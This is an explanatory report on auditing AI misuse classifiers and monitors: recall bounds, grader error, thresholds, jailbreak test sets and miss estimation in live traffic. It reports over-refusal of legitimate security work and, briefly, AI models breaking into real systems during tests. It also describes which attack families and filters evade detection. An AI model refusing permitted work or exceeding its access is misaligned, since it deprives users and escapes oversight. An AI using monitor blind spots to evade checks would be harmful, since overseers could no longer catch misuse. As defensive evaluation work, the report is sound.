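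*Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) reports that safety-trained models refused requests containing terms that sound like an attack at 2.72 times the rate of neutral requests with the same meaning. The requests came from defenders in an authorised competition, which is unusually good evidence that they were benign. Because the study measured the models' own refusals, its figures are not false positive rates for a separate classifier, but they are still relevant because a classifier can respond to the same words.

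Campbell reports that the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7% when the researchers removed statements such as "I'm on the blue team" from prompts. An auditor therefore shouldn't assume that legitimate users can avoid a false positive by explaining why they are asking.

A developer that reports one overall refusal rate should also report rates for the groups whose legitimate work is closest to the harm the classifier targets, with the number of requests behind each rate. For a biological-weapons classifier, these groups would include working biologists and microbiology students. For a cybersecurity classifier, they would include security teams, with rates broken down by task.

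### What a flag rate implies about recall

Harmful requests are another small group within the traffic, and the same arithmetic limits how many of them the classifier can have caught. Let F be the flag rate, π the prevalence, r the recall on live traffic and f the benign refusal rate. Every flag falls on either a harmful or a benign request, so

F = πr + (1 − π)f.

The last term cannot be negative. Dropping it gives πr ≤ F, and therefore

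r ≤ F / π.

Recall on live traffic can be no higher than the flag rate divided by the prevalence. With a flag rate of 0.05% and a prevalence of 0.1%, it is at most 50%. Out of 10 million requests, the classifier flags 5,000, while 10,000 are harmful. Even if every flag is correct, the classifier misses the other 5,000. At the same flag rate, other values of prevalence give these limits:

| Prevalence | Highest possible recall |
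|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100% (no constraint) |
| 0.05% | 100% (no constraint) |
| 0.1% | 50% |
| 0.5% | 10% |
| 1% | 5% |

This is the only conclusion about safety that a flag rate supports. A low flag rate can rule out high recall, but a high flag rate cannot establish it, because the flags may all fall on benign requests. Actual recall is also usually well below the limit, because precision is usually low when harmful requests are rare. If reviewers found that one flag in five was correct, recall in the 50% example would be 10%.

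An auditor can use the formula to check whether a developer's claims are consistent. A developer that claims 95% recall on live traffic and accepts that 0.1% of requests are harmful should have a flag rate of at least 0.095%. If it reports 0.05%, at least one of the three numbers is wrong or describes something different.

The flag rate and the prevalence must cover the same kind of misuse and be measured in the same unit. If 0.1% of requests involve misuse of any kind, most of it fraud, that figure can't be used to calculate a limit on recall for a classifier that looks only for weapons requests. Weapons requests may be so rare that the limit is 100%. Prevalence per conversation also can't be combined with a flag rate per request. If the prevalence estimate is a range, the lowest value is the safe one to use. For a range of 0.05% to 0.2%, the limit on recall could be anywhere from 25% to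 100%, so the auditor can't yet rule out perfect recall.

The formula also gives an upper limit on the benign refusal rate. The classifier cannot have flagged more benign requests than it flagged in total, so a flag rate of 0.05% means the benign refusal rate is at most very slightly above 0.05%.

### Cost to users and pressure to loosen the safeguard

At a flag rate of 0.05%, someone who sends 20 requests a day would trigger a flag about once every 100 days. At the 12.2% refusal rate in Scale's study, a security worker sending the same number would get two or three refusals a day. A person can reword the question or use another tool, but *Defensive Refusal Bias* points out that an autonomous defensive agent cannot. Refusals may also lead to harm from misuse, for example if an attack succeeds because the defenders could not get help in time, and the residual-harm product has no term for such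 harm.

The refusal rate also affects whether a developer will keep the safeguard running. Anthropic said that the 2025 prototype, which refused about 44% of traffic, might not be practical to deploy. Cunningham and colleagues wrote that the refusal rate and compute requirements of even the improved version had limited its viability. High recall in testing provides no protection if the company never deploys the classifier or switches it off. A low refusal rate is therefore some evidence that users and sales teams will not push the company to remove the safeguard.

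Developers sometimes deliberately accept a higher refusal rate. For Fable 5, Anthropic widened what it calls the safety margin, the band of benign and low-risk requests that the classifiers block as a precaution. It also started with a very broad biology classifier, which it says let it give users access to the model while it continued to work on the safeguards. A high refusal rate at launch may therefore reflect caution, and a later fall may reflect a more precise classifier or a looser threshold. When the rate falls between two versions, an auditor should ask for the recall of both on the same test set, each at the threshold used in deployment.

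## Checking recall on an adversarial test set

A developer may report high recall because the classifier is good or because the attacks in the test set are easy to catch. An auditor can work out which by asking, in order:

1. Where did the attacks come from?
2. Did the classifier train on similar attacks?
3. Which harms and languages does the set cover?
4. Who decided whether an attack succeeded, and how often were they wrong?
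5. Did the developer fix the threshold before running the test?
6. Which layer stopped the attacks?

The auditor can then calculate how far chance could have moved the result.

The main example is a test that Anthropic published in February 2025. Sharma and colleagues ran computer-generated attacks against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with and without classifiers for chemical weapons. The classifiers reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%.

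The size of the set is uncertain. Anthropic's announcement gives it as 10,000 prompts, but the paper reports the result for held-out attacks, and its held-out set contains 5,681. That set is part of a larger collection, so both numbers may be correct but describe different sets. An auditor should ask Anthropic which set the 4.4% describes and use the smaller number until it confirms the larger one.

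### Where the attacks came from

Sharma and colleagues built the attacks by combining elements of published attacks, attacks that Anthropic's testers had found against earlier prototypes, and text transformations such as translation and rewording. They then removed every prompt that failed to get a harmful answer from a model without safety training.

Without classifiers, 86% of these attacks succeeded against Claude, compared with about 14% in the red-teaming sample. The two tests used different versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and different grading rules, but the filter probably explains most of the gap. Any safeguard will look effective on a test set full of attacks that fail even against an unprotected model.

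Old attacks can have the same effect. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models with known attacks from papers, practitioners and community submissions. They could not reproduce the published success rates for some attacks. One reason they give is that newer models may resist attacks that are several years old. Another is that researchers define success differently. Some count any answer that isn't a refusal, while others require an answer that achieves the harmful goal. An auditor should therefore ask when each attack first appeared and how often it succeeds today against the same model without the classifier.

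### Overlap with training data

A classifier trained on the test attacks may only have memorised them. Sharma and colleagues guarded against this by building the held-out set from elements and transformations they had not used to augment the training data. Some of the attacks were entirely new, and some specifically targeted systems with classifiers.

Removing duplicate prompts would have been a much weaker precaution, as an experiment by Tehabsim and colleagues shows. The detector that caught only 0.2% of one family of attacks on Llama 3 compares each request with a bank of 1,600 example prompts, half of them malicious. The researchers replaced 200 of the malicious examples with prompts in the style of that family. None of the new prompts appeared in the test, yet detection of the family rose to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%.

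With Mistral, another open model, the same change reduced detection of the target family from 43.8% to 32.4% and average detection of the other families from 47.2% to 9.5%. An auditor should therefore ask for recall on whole families of attacks that the developer kept out of training, and for the results on every other family after each update.

Overlap can also make a system look worse than it is. After running their benchmark, Maple and colleagues found that one of the eight models had helped generate one of the attacks and select the settings for others. These attacks may have been unusually effective against that model. The researchers kept the model in the results, disclosed the overlap and calculated that removing the attack it had helped generate would not change its grade.

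### Coverage of harms and languages

All the attacks in Anthropic's synthetic test targeted ten questions about chemical weapons, so the result provides no evidence about biological weapons or cyberattacks. It provides only limited evidence about other chemical weapons questions, because even questions in a single set can differ greatly in difficulty. When red-teamers attacked Anthropic's earlier prototype using a separate set of ten questions, four of their reports contained a successful answer to the hardest question and over 30 contained one to the easiest.

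Maple and colleagues covered much more ground, with 24 requests in each of eleven categories of harm. They sent each request to the models in plain wording and then in disguise. An automated grader, whose errors matter a good deal, judged what share of the answers were unsafe:

| Harm | Plain requests | Disguised requests |
|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.6% | 16.7% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.7% | 17.9% |
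| Hate | 17.7% | 21.8% |
| Sexual content | 20.3% | 17.7% |

The models refused plain requests about violence and weapons most reliably, but these categories also showed the largest increases in failure rate under attack. A low failure rate on plainly worded requests therefore can't replace an adversarial test. Even this benchmark leaves out multi-turn conversations, images and models that use tools.

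A test should also include plain harmful requests and harmless requests in disguise. Three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe answers to disguised requests than to plain ones. One explanation Maple and colleagues consider is that the models refused because they recognised the disguise. A classifier that flags requests because of the disguise could score well on disguised attacks while missing the same requests in ordinary words.

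Recall also needs to be reported separately for each language. Suppose a test set has 9,500 attacks in English and 500 in Indonesian, and the classifier catches 97% of the English attacks and 40% of the Indonesian ones. Overall recall is 94%, even though 60% of the Indonesian attacks get through. Translating English attacks is a reasonable start, but native speakers may phrase requests in ways that a translation doesn't reproduce.

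The narrowest recall claims cover a single technique. For example, Anthropic claims that its new classifier for Fable 5 blocks one particular bypass technique in over 99% of cases.

### Who decided that an attack succeeded

Calculating a classifier's recall requires labeled requests, whereas calculating an attack success rate requires labeled answers. When there are thousands of answers, another language model usually labels them.

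In the synthetic test, the grading model compared each answer with a list of topics taken from the answers of a model without safeguards. An attack counted as successful if the answer covered at least 25% of the topics, including at least two harmful ones, and answered the original question. In the earlier red-teaming, an answer had to score at least half as much as an unrestricted model's answer to count as a success. Changing the rule for success would change the 4.4% figure even if the classifiers stayed the same.

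A grading model can also refuse to grade a submission. In a public demonstration of the classifiers, Anthropic's grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those for one question. Anthropic estimated that a corrected grader would have changed 0.26% of all outcomes, so the effect was small in this case.

The errors in the MLCommons benchmark are far larger. Maple and colleagues compared their automated grader with human labels on 859 answers. The grader labelled 16.4% of the hazardous answers safe and 37.9% of the safe answers hazardous. The human labels are also imperfect. Nine reviewers labelled the first 40 answers and agreed closely on the final judgement (reliability 0.88), but a single reviewer labelled each of the rest.

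If the grader's error rates are known, an auditor can correct for them with the Rogan-Gladen formula, which comes from epidemiology, where it estimates how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Let q be the share of answers that the grader calls hazardous, p the true share, a the share of hazardous answers it judges safe, and b the share of safe answers it flags. The grader flags some answers of each kind:

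q = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

Solving for p gives

p = (q − b) / (1 − a − b).

Suppose a grader with the MLCommons error rates reports that 40% of answers are hazardous. The true share is then (0.40 − 0.379) / (1 − 0.164 − 0.379), or about 5%. For 1,000 answers, the counts would be:

| | Judged hazardous | Judged safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actually hazardous | 38 | 8 | 46 |
| Actually safe | 362 | 592 | 954 |
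| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

Nine in ten of the reported failures are false alarms. The corrected share is also very imprecise, because it depends on a small difference between two large numbers. Even if all 859 human-labelled answers had been safe, the 95% confidence interval for the false-flag rate would run from 34.7% to 41.1%. The corrected share would be about 11% at the lower end of that interval and below zero at the upper end.

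The formula also gives impossible results for the benchmark's own figures. The grader called 11.08% of answers to plain requests unsafe and 18.65% of answers to disguised ones, which the formula corrects to about −59% and −42%. If the grader really flagged 37.9% of safe answers, neither original rate could be that low, so the error rates from the 859 answers evidently don't apply to the benchmark's answers as a whole. Those 859 answers came from only 15 requests and a different group of models, and they may have been unusually hard to grade.

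Maple and colleagues advise against treating the unsafe rates as precise estimates, but they consider the grader stable enough to rank models. They acknowledge that the grader's errors may vary between models and attacks, which could make the ranking wrong too. An auditor should ask for the grader's error rates on a random sample of answers from the test in question, measured separately for each system being compared.

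For Anthropic's 4.4%, missed successes are more worrying than false alarms, because attacks blocked by the classifiers produce no answer for the grader to flag by mistake. If the grader had missed 16.4% of successful attacks and raised no false alarms, the true success rate would have been 5.3%.

### Whether the threshold was fixed beforehand

Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *CTO*, reports recall at two thresholds for a small security model from his company, Alias Robotics. He tested it on WildJailbreak, a public set, using 2,000 harmful requests in disguise and 210 harmless requests that resemble them. The model had no training specific to this set. The 95% intervals below use the usual approximation:

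| | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 88.9% (87.5% to 90.3%) | 95.5% (94.6% to 96.4%) |
| Harmful requests missed | 222 of 2,000 | 90 of 2,000 |
| False positive rate | 6.7% (3.3% to 10.0%) | 16.2% (11.2% to 21.2%) |
| Benign requests flagged | 14 of 210 | 34 of 210 |

Lowering the threshold removes about three-fifths of the misses and more than doubles the false positives. A developer who chose the threshold after running this test could quote 95.5% recall and then deploy the classifier at 0.3. An auditor should ask for the deployed threshold and a record showing that the developer chose it before seeing the test results.

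The benign set is too small to show that a classifier is suitable for ordinary traffic. Even if the model had flagged none of the 210 requests, the 95% upper bound on its false positive rate would be about 1.4% by the rule of three, 28 times the 0.05% flag rate that Anthropic reports for its newer system. Showing with 95% confidence that a rate is below 0.05% takes about 6,000 benign requests with no flags. The 210 requests are also deliberately difficult, so the 6.7% false positive rate on them does not predict the rate for ordinary users.

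Mayoral-Vilches reports 98.4% precision for a two-stage version, but about 90% of the requests in the test set are harmful. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, the same recall (94.4%) and false positive rate (14.8%) would give a precision of about 0.6%.

Some developers report the AUROC, which doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The Alias Robotics model scores 0.966. But a high AUROC doesn't guarantee high recall at a usable threshold. With Llama 2, the detector with the example bank had an AUROC of 0.942 for one family of attacks, but it caught 11.4% of those attacks at a false positive rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%.

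The requests used to set the threshold also matter. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for the same detector on Llama 3 in three ways:

| Prompts used to set the threshold | Intended false positive rate | Actual rate on real users' prompts | Average recall over twelve families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated instructions | 5% | 11.6% | 93.3% |
| Real users' prompts | 5% | 3.2% | 74.2% |
| Real users' prompts | 1% | 0.6% | 17.4% |

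At the threshold that gives 93.3% recall, the classifier produces more false positives on real prompts than a large service could tolerate. Lowering the false positive rate closer to a tolerable level reduces recall to less than a fifth of that figure. A recall figure should therefore come with a false positive rate measured on realistic traffic at the same threshold.

Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds with the highest recall on their "jailbreaking dataset" that stayed within their caps on false positives. It is unclear whether this dataset included the held-out attacks. If it did, the 4.4% is somewhat optimistic. The bias is probably small, since they adjusted only two thresholds against thousands of attacks. Anthropic could settle this by saying which attacks it used.

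### Which layer stopped the attacks

The 4.4% reflects Claude's own refusals as well as an input classifier and an output classifier. The added classifiers stopped

(86 − 4.4) / 86 = 94.9%

of the attacks that the model alone would have answered. Anthropic's statement that the system refused over 95% of attacks is also correct, but it includes the 14% that Claude refused unaided.

The two percentages are close here because Claude alone refused so few attacks. A different model might refuse 90% of attacks by itself and 95% with a classifier. Its developer could then report that the system blocks 95% of attacks, although the classifier stopped only half of those the model would have answered.

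Neither figure measures the input classifier's recall. Sharma and colleagues found that output classifiers outperformed input classifiers on the held-out attacks, so the input classifier would probably have done worse alone. Output classifiers had weaknesses too, and Cunningham and colleagues later replaced them with the exchange classifier. An auditor assessing a pre-request classifier needs its separate result on the same attacks.

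Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, measured the two stages separately. They collected 417 harmful prompts and 417 benign ones on matching topics, applied ten attack methods to the harmful prompts, and ran several safety filters on both the requests and the models' answers. The results for one attack method against Llama 3.1 8B show how much depends on the filter:

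| Filter | Caught at input | Caught at output | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 5% | 24% | 76% |
| Llama Guard | 56% | 61% | 20% |
| Prompt Guard | 100% | 5% | 0% |
| GradSafe (input only) | 0% | not applicable | 100% |

The same attack always got past one filter but never got past another. Llama Guard missed 44% of the attacks when it checked only the input, and 20% when it checked both the input and the output. An attack that gets past a filter doesn't always succeed, though. Even with no filter, this method got harmful answers from the model only 38% of the time.

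Xin and colleagues conclude that nearly every attack method they tested can be detected by at least one filter, and that earlier studies without filters may have overstated the practical danger. The first conclusion is weaker than it sounds because a developer doesn't know in advance which filter will catch the next attack, and running all of them would combine their false positives. Six filters that each flag 2% of benign requests could together flag up to 12%. The researchers say that the filters still need a better balance between catching attacks and avoiding disruption to users. The second conclusion is more persuasive, although the attacks were designed mainly to defeat the models, and attackers who knew about a filter would try to get past it too.

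### How many independent attacks the set contains

If the prompts in Anthropic's test were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 4.4% success rate would be 4.0% to 4.8% with 10,000 prompts and 3.9% to 4.9% with 5,681, so the disagreement over the size of the set makes little difference.

Similarity between the prompts could matter much more. Suppose the 10,000 prompts form 200 families of 50 variations each, and results within a family have a correlation of 0.5. A correlation of 0 would mean the result of one attack doesn't help predict the results of others in its family, and 1 would mean they all succeed or fail together. At 0.5, if one attack succeeds, the chance that another from the same family succeeds rises from 4.4% to about 52%.

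Statisticians account for this by dividing the sample size by the design effect. For families of size k and correlation ρ, this is

1 + (k − 1)ρ.

Here it is 1 + 49 × 0.5 = 25.5, so 10,000 prompts are worth only about 390 independent ones. The interval widens accordingly:

| Assumption | Effective sample | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 independent prompts | 10,000 | 4.0% to 4.8% |
| 5,681 independent prompts | 5,681 | 3.9% to 4.9% |
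| 10,000 prompts in families of 50, correlation 0.5 | about 390 | 2.4% to 6.4% |
| 5,681 prompts in families of 50, correlation 0.5 | about 220 | 1.7% to 7.1% |

The families and the correlation are invented, but the ten questions are real. If the 5,681 attempts divide evenly among them, each question has about 568. Even a correlation of 0.05 between attempts at the same question would reduce the effective sample to about 190. Anthropic calculated its error bars as if every attempt were independent, so they are probably too narrow. An auditor with the individual results could resample whole questions and whole attack families to get a more realistic interval.

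Generating more variations within each family barely helps. Doubling each family to 100 prompts would raise the total to 20,000 but increase the effective sample only from 392 to 396. Doubling the number of families instead would double the effective sample to 784.

### Certified bounds on the missed-attack rate

To decide whether a classifier's miss rate is within a limit, an auditor needs an upper bound on that rate more than a central estimate. The Clopper–Pearson method provides one without using the normal approximation. It finds the highest true miss rate that would give at least a 5% chance of seeing the observed number of misses or fewer. For 2 misses in 500 attacks, the observed rate is 0.4% and the upper bound is about 1.3%. With no misses, the bound is nearly the same as the one from the rule of three.

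Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, use this bound to choose between versions of a safeguard. In their setting, a language model reads written instructions and decides whether to block or allow each request. It gives no score, so the developer has no threshold to adjust and has to change the instructions instead. Their simpler method has three steps:

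1. Generate a fixed group of candidate instructions using training data.
2. Test each candidate on separate attacks, and keep those whose upper bound on the miss rate is below the limit.
3. From these, choose the candidate that allows the most benign requests. If no candidate qualifies, certify none.

The bound has to allow for the number of candidates, because testing more of them makes it more likely that one will pass by luck. Jawad and colleagues divide the permitted chance of error by the number of candidates. Suppose a candidate misses none of 500 attacks. The 95% upper bound is 0.6% if it was the only candidate. If it was one of 20, the permitted chance of error falls from 5% to 0.25%, and the bound doubles to 1.2%.

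This correction isn't enough if the developer looks at the results, rewrites the instructions and tests again on the same attacks. The researchers propose a second method for this case, which limits how much each round of testing reveals about the protected test set and ends testing when another round would invalidate the guarantee. A developer who has tuned a classifier on the same test set for months without these limits can't treat the latest result as a guarantee. An auditor should ask how many versions the developer has run on the set, or use a new one.

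All these guarantees assume that the test attacks and future attacks come independently from the same distribution. In the researchers' experiments on four datasets, the chosen safeguards stayed within their limits on further held-out examples. Those examples came from the same datasets, so the experiments show that the method works when the assumption holds, but not whether it holds for real attackers, who may learn from each block. Human red-teamers can look for attacks that a fixed test set doesn't contain.

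Suppose a classifier has a certified miss rate of at most 5%, and attackers then discover a family of attacks like the one Tehabsim and colleagues' detector almost never caught. If that family makes up a tenth of future attacks and the classifier misses 99.8% of it, the overall miss rate could reach 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 99.8%, or about 14.5%. The certificate would still be correct for the kinds of attacks sampled for the test. To use it in a claim about next year's misuse, the developer would need separate evidence that next year's attacks will resemble those in the test.

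## Estimating missed harmful requests in live traffic

In 2025, Anthropic tested a classifier on queries about nuclear weapons. It caught 94.8% of them with no false positives. According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), the company trained and tested it on synthetic prompts based on a list of warning signs that the US National Nuclear Security Administration had developed during a year of red-teaming. The 94.8% is therefore recall on prompts that show those signs. Recall on live traffic depends on what people actually send, and it is harder to measure because live requests arrive without labels.

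### Two ways for harmful traffic to change

Recall on live traffic is a weighted average over the kinds of harmful request that people send:

r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

Here w₁ is the share of harmful requests that belong to the first kind, r₁ is the classifier's recall on that kind, and so on. Suppose a classifier catches 99% of crude requests, which state plainly what the person wants, and 50% of skilled ones, which don't. It runs on the service with 10 million requests a day and a benign refusal rate of 0.05%. Here is one day at the start, and then after each of two changes:

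| | At the start | Twice as many harmful requests | Same number, more of them skilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude requests | 900 | 1,800 | 500 |
| Skilled requests | 100 | 200 | 500 |
| Missed | 59 | 118 | 255 |
| Recall | 94.1% | 94.1% | 74.5% |
| Total flags | about 5,940 | about 6,880 | about 5,745 |

When only the prevalence doubles, misses double too, but recall stays at 94.1% and a test result from the original mix still applies. When only the mix changes, recall falls by almost 20 points and misses more than quadruple. Statisticians call this second kind of change a distribution shift. The flag count is again a poor warning sign, because it rises by about 16% when recall is unchanged and falls slightly when recall drops.

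Recall can differ between kinds of request by much more than the gap between 99% and 50%. Tehabsim and colleagues tested one detector on 850 harmful requests, with and without the same published disguise. On Llama 3, it caught 96.9% of the plain versions and 0.7% of the disguised ones. If half the people sending such requests adopted the disguise, recall would drop to about 49%, even though they were still asking for the same things.

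A developer who knows the recall for each kind of request but not their mix in live traffic can say only that live recall lies between the lowest and highest figures, here 50% and 99%. Live recall can fall outside that range if people send a kind of request that the test set didn't include. The mix will shift towards skilled requests as attackers learn from blocks, and it can also change when a new model or a launch in another country brings in different users.

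A change in benign traffic affects recall only if the developer responds by moving the threshold, for instance to stop the refusal rate from rising.

### Why reviewing the flags is not enough

Reviewers who read every flagged request would confirm 941 harmful requests on the first day in the table and 745 on the day with more skilled requests. If they calculated recall from only the requests they had reviewed, they would get 100% on both days, because the classifier caught every harmful request they know about. This is called verification bias in medical testing, where it occurs when only patients who test positive have their diagnosis checked.

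The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a review in which Anthropic ran Claude Sonnet 5 over every human turn from the period when the filters were off. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming. Staff read the 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is decent evidence about the flagged transcripts, but it doesn't show how many harmful chats Sonnet 5 missed. Even if staff had also read 3,000 randomly chosen unflagged chats and found no misuse, by the rule of three up to 0.1% of all unflagged chats, or about 133,000, could still have been harmful.

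How much verification bias matters depends on what the first screen looks for. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of the company's own test transcripts, not user traffic, for cases where Claude had broken into real systems. The first stage scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and escalated 9.2 million, about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. Setting the rest aside was reasonable because breaking into an outside system requires internet access. A classifier that screens for harmful intent has no equally clear sign to look for.

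The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and none of similar or worse severity. This is only a weak check on recall. If the four were a random sample of all incidents, a search with a true recall of only 47% would still find all of them 5% of the time. An earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts had left out other transcripts that turned out to have internet access, a failure that no recall figure would reveal. Anthropic discovered these transcripts only while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator, and one of them contained the fourth incident. An auditor should therefore ask which traffic a review could have drawn from, as well as how well the reviewers judged what they saw.

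### What random review costs

The direct way to estimate misses is to review a random sample of the requests that the classifier passed. Because misses are rare, the sample has to be very large. By the rule of three, reviewers would have to check about 3 million passed requests and find no misses to show with 95% confidence that at most one passed request in a million is a miss.

The next table gives the limits for smaller samples too. It assumes that reviewers found no misses, and that they also read all the flags and confirmed 941 harmful requests that day:

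| Passed requests reviewed | Most misses per million | Most misses in 10 million | Lowest recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 300 | 3,000 | 24% |
| 100,000 | 30 | 300 | 76% |
| 3,000,000 | 1 | 10 | 99% |

The result of reviewing 10,000 requests would be consistent with a classifier that misses three-quarters of harmful requests. Reviewing 3 million requests, at one a minute for eight hours a day, would take one person 6,250 working days, or about 28 years.

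A single miss raises the required sample size to about 4.7 million requests. The example classifier misses 59 requests in 10 million, so a sample of 3 million would contain about 18 misses, and the developer could not truthfully claim a miss rate of one per million.

Reviewers' mistakes matter at this scale. If they wrongly label 1 in 10,000 benign requests as harmful, a sample of 3 million will produce about 300 false positives alongside the 18 real ones, so someone has to reread every request labeled harmful. If they miss a fifth of the harmful requests, the sample has to grow to 3.75 million to support the same limit.

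### Sampling more heavily near the threshold

A request that scored 0.49 against a threshold of 0.5 is more likely to be a miss than one that scored 0.01. A developer can therefore review a larger share of the requests just below the threshold and correct for this afterwards, by counting each miss as many times as the number of requests it stands for. If band h contains Nₕ passed requests, and reviewers read nₕ of them at random and find xₕ misses, the estimated total is

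M = Σ xₕNₕ / nₕ.

Suppose reviewers divide one day's passed requests into three bands:

| Score | Passed | Reviewed | Misses found | Each stands for | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 15 | 2 | 30 |
| 0.1 to 0.4 | 490,000 | 9,800 | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| Below 0.1 | 9,500,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 1,900 | 0 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 19,800 | 16 | | 80 |

If the true number of misses were 80, a simple random sample of 19,800 requests would probably contain none of them. The weighted sample contained 16, which is enough to study what the classifier gets wrong.

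The estimate of 80 is still fragile because one miss in the lowest band would have added 1,900 to it. Finding none among the 5,000 requests sampled there is consistent with up to 5,700 misses in that band. Sampling near the threshold works well for requests that the classifier almost caught but badly for those it confidently scored as harmless.

The results of Tehabsim and colleagues include both situations. One detector on Llama 2 missed most of a family of attacks that scored just below its threshold, and reviewers sampling near the threshold would soon have found them. A different detector, on Llama 3, ranked the same family so badly that a randomly chosen attack outscored a randomly chosen benign prompt only 9% of the time. Most of those attacks would be in the lowest band, where reviewers read the smallest share of requests. An auditor should ask how many requests were reviewed in each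 band and calculate the upper limit for the lowest band separately. If reviewers skipped that band, no weighting can correct the estimate.

### A slower, stronger second classifier

The developer can also run a more capable and more expensive classifier on a sample of passed requests, and have people read only what it flags. Suppose it screens 1 million of the 10 million requests passed each day and flags 2,000, of which reviewers confirm 5 as harmful. Multiplying by ten gives an estimate of 50 misses a day. Reviewers read 2,000 requests instead of a million, but the estimate leaves out harmful requests that both classifiers missed. If the second classifier catches a share s of the first one's misses, the corrected estimate is 50 / s misses a day.

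The second classifier's overall recall is usually too high a value for s, because the first classifier's misses are mostly hard cases. Suppose the second classifier catches 99.5% of crude requests and 70% of skilled ones. On the original mix of 900 crude and 100 skilled requests, its recall is 96.6%. But the first classifier missed 9 crude requests and 50 skilled ones, and if the second catches these at the same rates, its recall on them is about 75%. Using 75% for s gives a corrected estimate of 67 misses a day, compared with 52 using 96.6%. If the second classifier tends to miss the same skilled requests as the first, s is lower still.

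### Anthropic's self-assessment system

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, October 2026) described a monitor that Anthropic had been running since June. After each response, the system appends a short instruction for Claude to assess the conversation. Claude states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, and adds a one-sentence explanation. Users don't see the assessment, and Business Today reports that the system flags conversations for investigation without blocking them.

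The method adds little computation because it reuses intermediate results the model still holds in memory from processing the conversation. *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports an increase of under 2%, compared with nearly 25% for some separate safety models.

Zhang and colleagues compared self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 with a stronger classifier, a model that works from a written prompt. At a 1% false positive rate, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that the stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of those it labeled high priority.

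It is tempting to read the 78% as recall, but recall is a share of the harmful conversations, and this is a share of the conversations that another classifier flagged. Suppose that 1,000 conversations out of a million are harmful. The stronger classifier also flags 1,000, but only 700 of these are harmful. Self-assessment flags 780 of the 1,000, made up of 600 harmful conversations and 180 harmless ones. Its true recall then depends on the 300 harmful conversations that the stronger classifier missed:

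| | It catches few of the 300 | It catches most of the 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations caught from the stronger classifier's flags | 600 | 600 |
| Harmful conversations caught from the other 300 | 30 | 270 |
| Agreement with the stronger classifier | 78% | 78% |
| True recall | 63% | 87% |

If Anthropic counted false positives against the same reference, the harmful conversations that only self-assessment caught would be among them. At a 1% false positive rate, about 10,000 of the million conversations would be labeled false positives, and these could easily include 270 that were actually harmful.

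Anthropic's training method is another reason for caution. 凤凰网 reports that a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, wrote the example assessments, and that later training rewarded Claude for assigning priorities close to that model's. If Mythos Preview or a similar model also supplied the reference flags, the 78% partly measures how closely self-assessment reproduces that model's judgements, including its mistakes. According to the same report, the system still caught at least 80% to 90% of fraud after the researchers removed all examples of fraud from the training data, which is somewhat reassuring about distribution shift.

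An auditor would also want the 78% recalculated using only conversations in which Claude gave a useful answer, because conversations that Claude refused can count as correct flags even though they add little to residual harm. The assessments already record refusals, so Anthropic should be able to calculate this figure.

Self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified, which is the strongest evidence that it adds something. 凤凰网 gives the example of one business customer responsible for more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse. The case also shows that an upper limit on last month's misses may be a poor guide to next month's, because one new customer can add more misses than the sampling error would suggest.

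### Two detectors and the cases they share

Ecologists use capture-recapture to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, catch a second batch and see how many already have marks. An auditor can do the same with two detectors. Suppose reviewers confirm 80 harmful requests among the first detector's flags and 70 among the second's, and 60 requests appear in both groups. Together the detectors have found 80 + 70 − 60 = 90 different harmful requests.

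The second detector caught 60 of the first one's 80 cases, or 75%. If it also catches 75% of all harmful requests, then its 70 cases are 75% of the total, which is therefore

80 × 70 / 60 ≈ 93.

About three cases escaped both detectors, and the first detector's recall is 80 / 93, or 86%. Nobody had to review any unflagged requests.

The calculation assumes that the detectors are independent, so that a request one of them misses is no harder than average for the other. If the traffic contained another 107 harmful requests, worded in a way that neither detector recognises, the reviewers would still count 80, 70 and 60, and the formula would still give 93. But the true total would be 200, and the first detector's recall would be 40% instead of 86%. Shared blind spots always make the estimate too low. Detectors that specialise in different kinds of harm make it too high, because they rarely catch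 the same request.

Two detectors can miss the same harmful requests even if they work differently. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) tested monitors that read a model's internal activity. They failed on harmful requests framed as persuasion, as a judgement from the text alone would, and caught fewer harmful prompts than the model's own refusals did.

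Tehabsim and colleagues provide an even clearer case. On Llama 3, with thresholds set for a 1% false positive rate, four detectors that read the model's internal signals caught none of the attacks in one family. Capture-recapture with any two of them would not have revealed that the family existed. A much simpler detector, which measures how unusual the text looks, caught every attack in that family but an average of only 16% across all twelve families.

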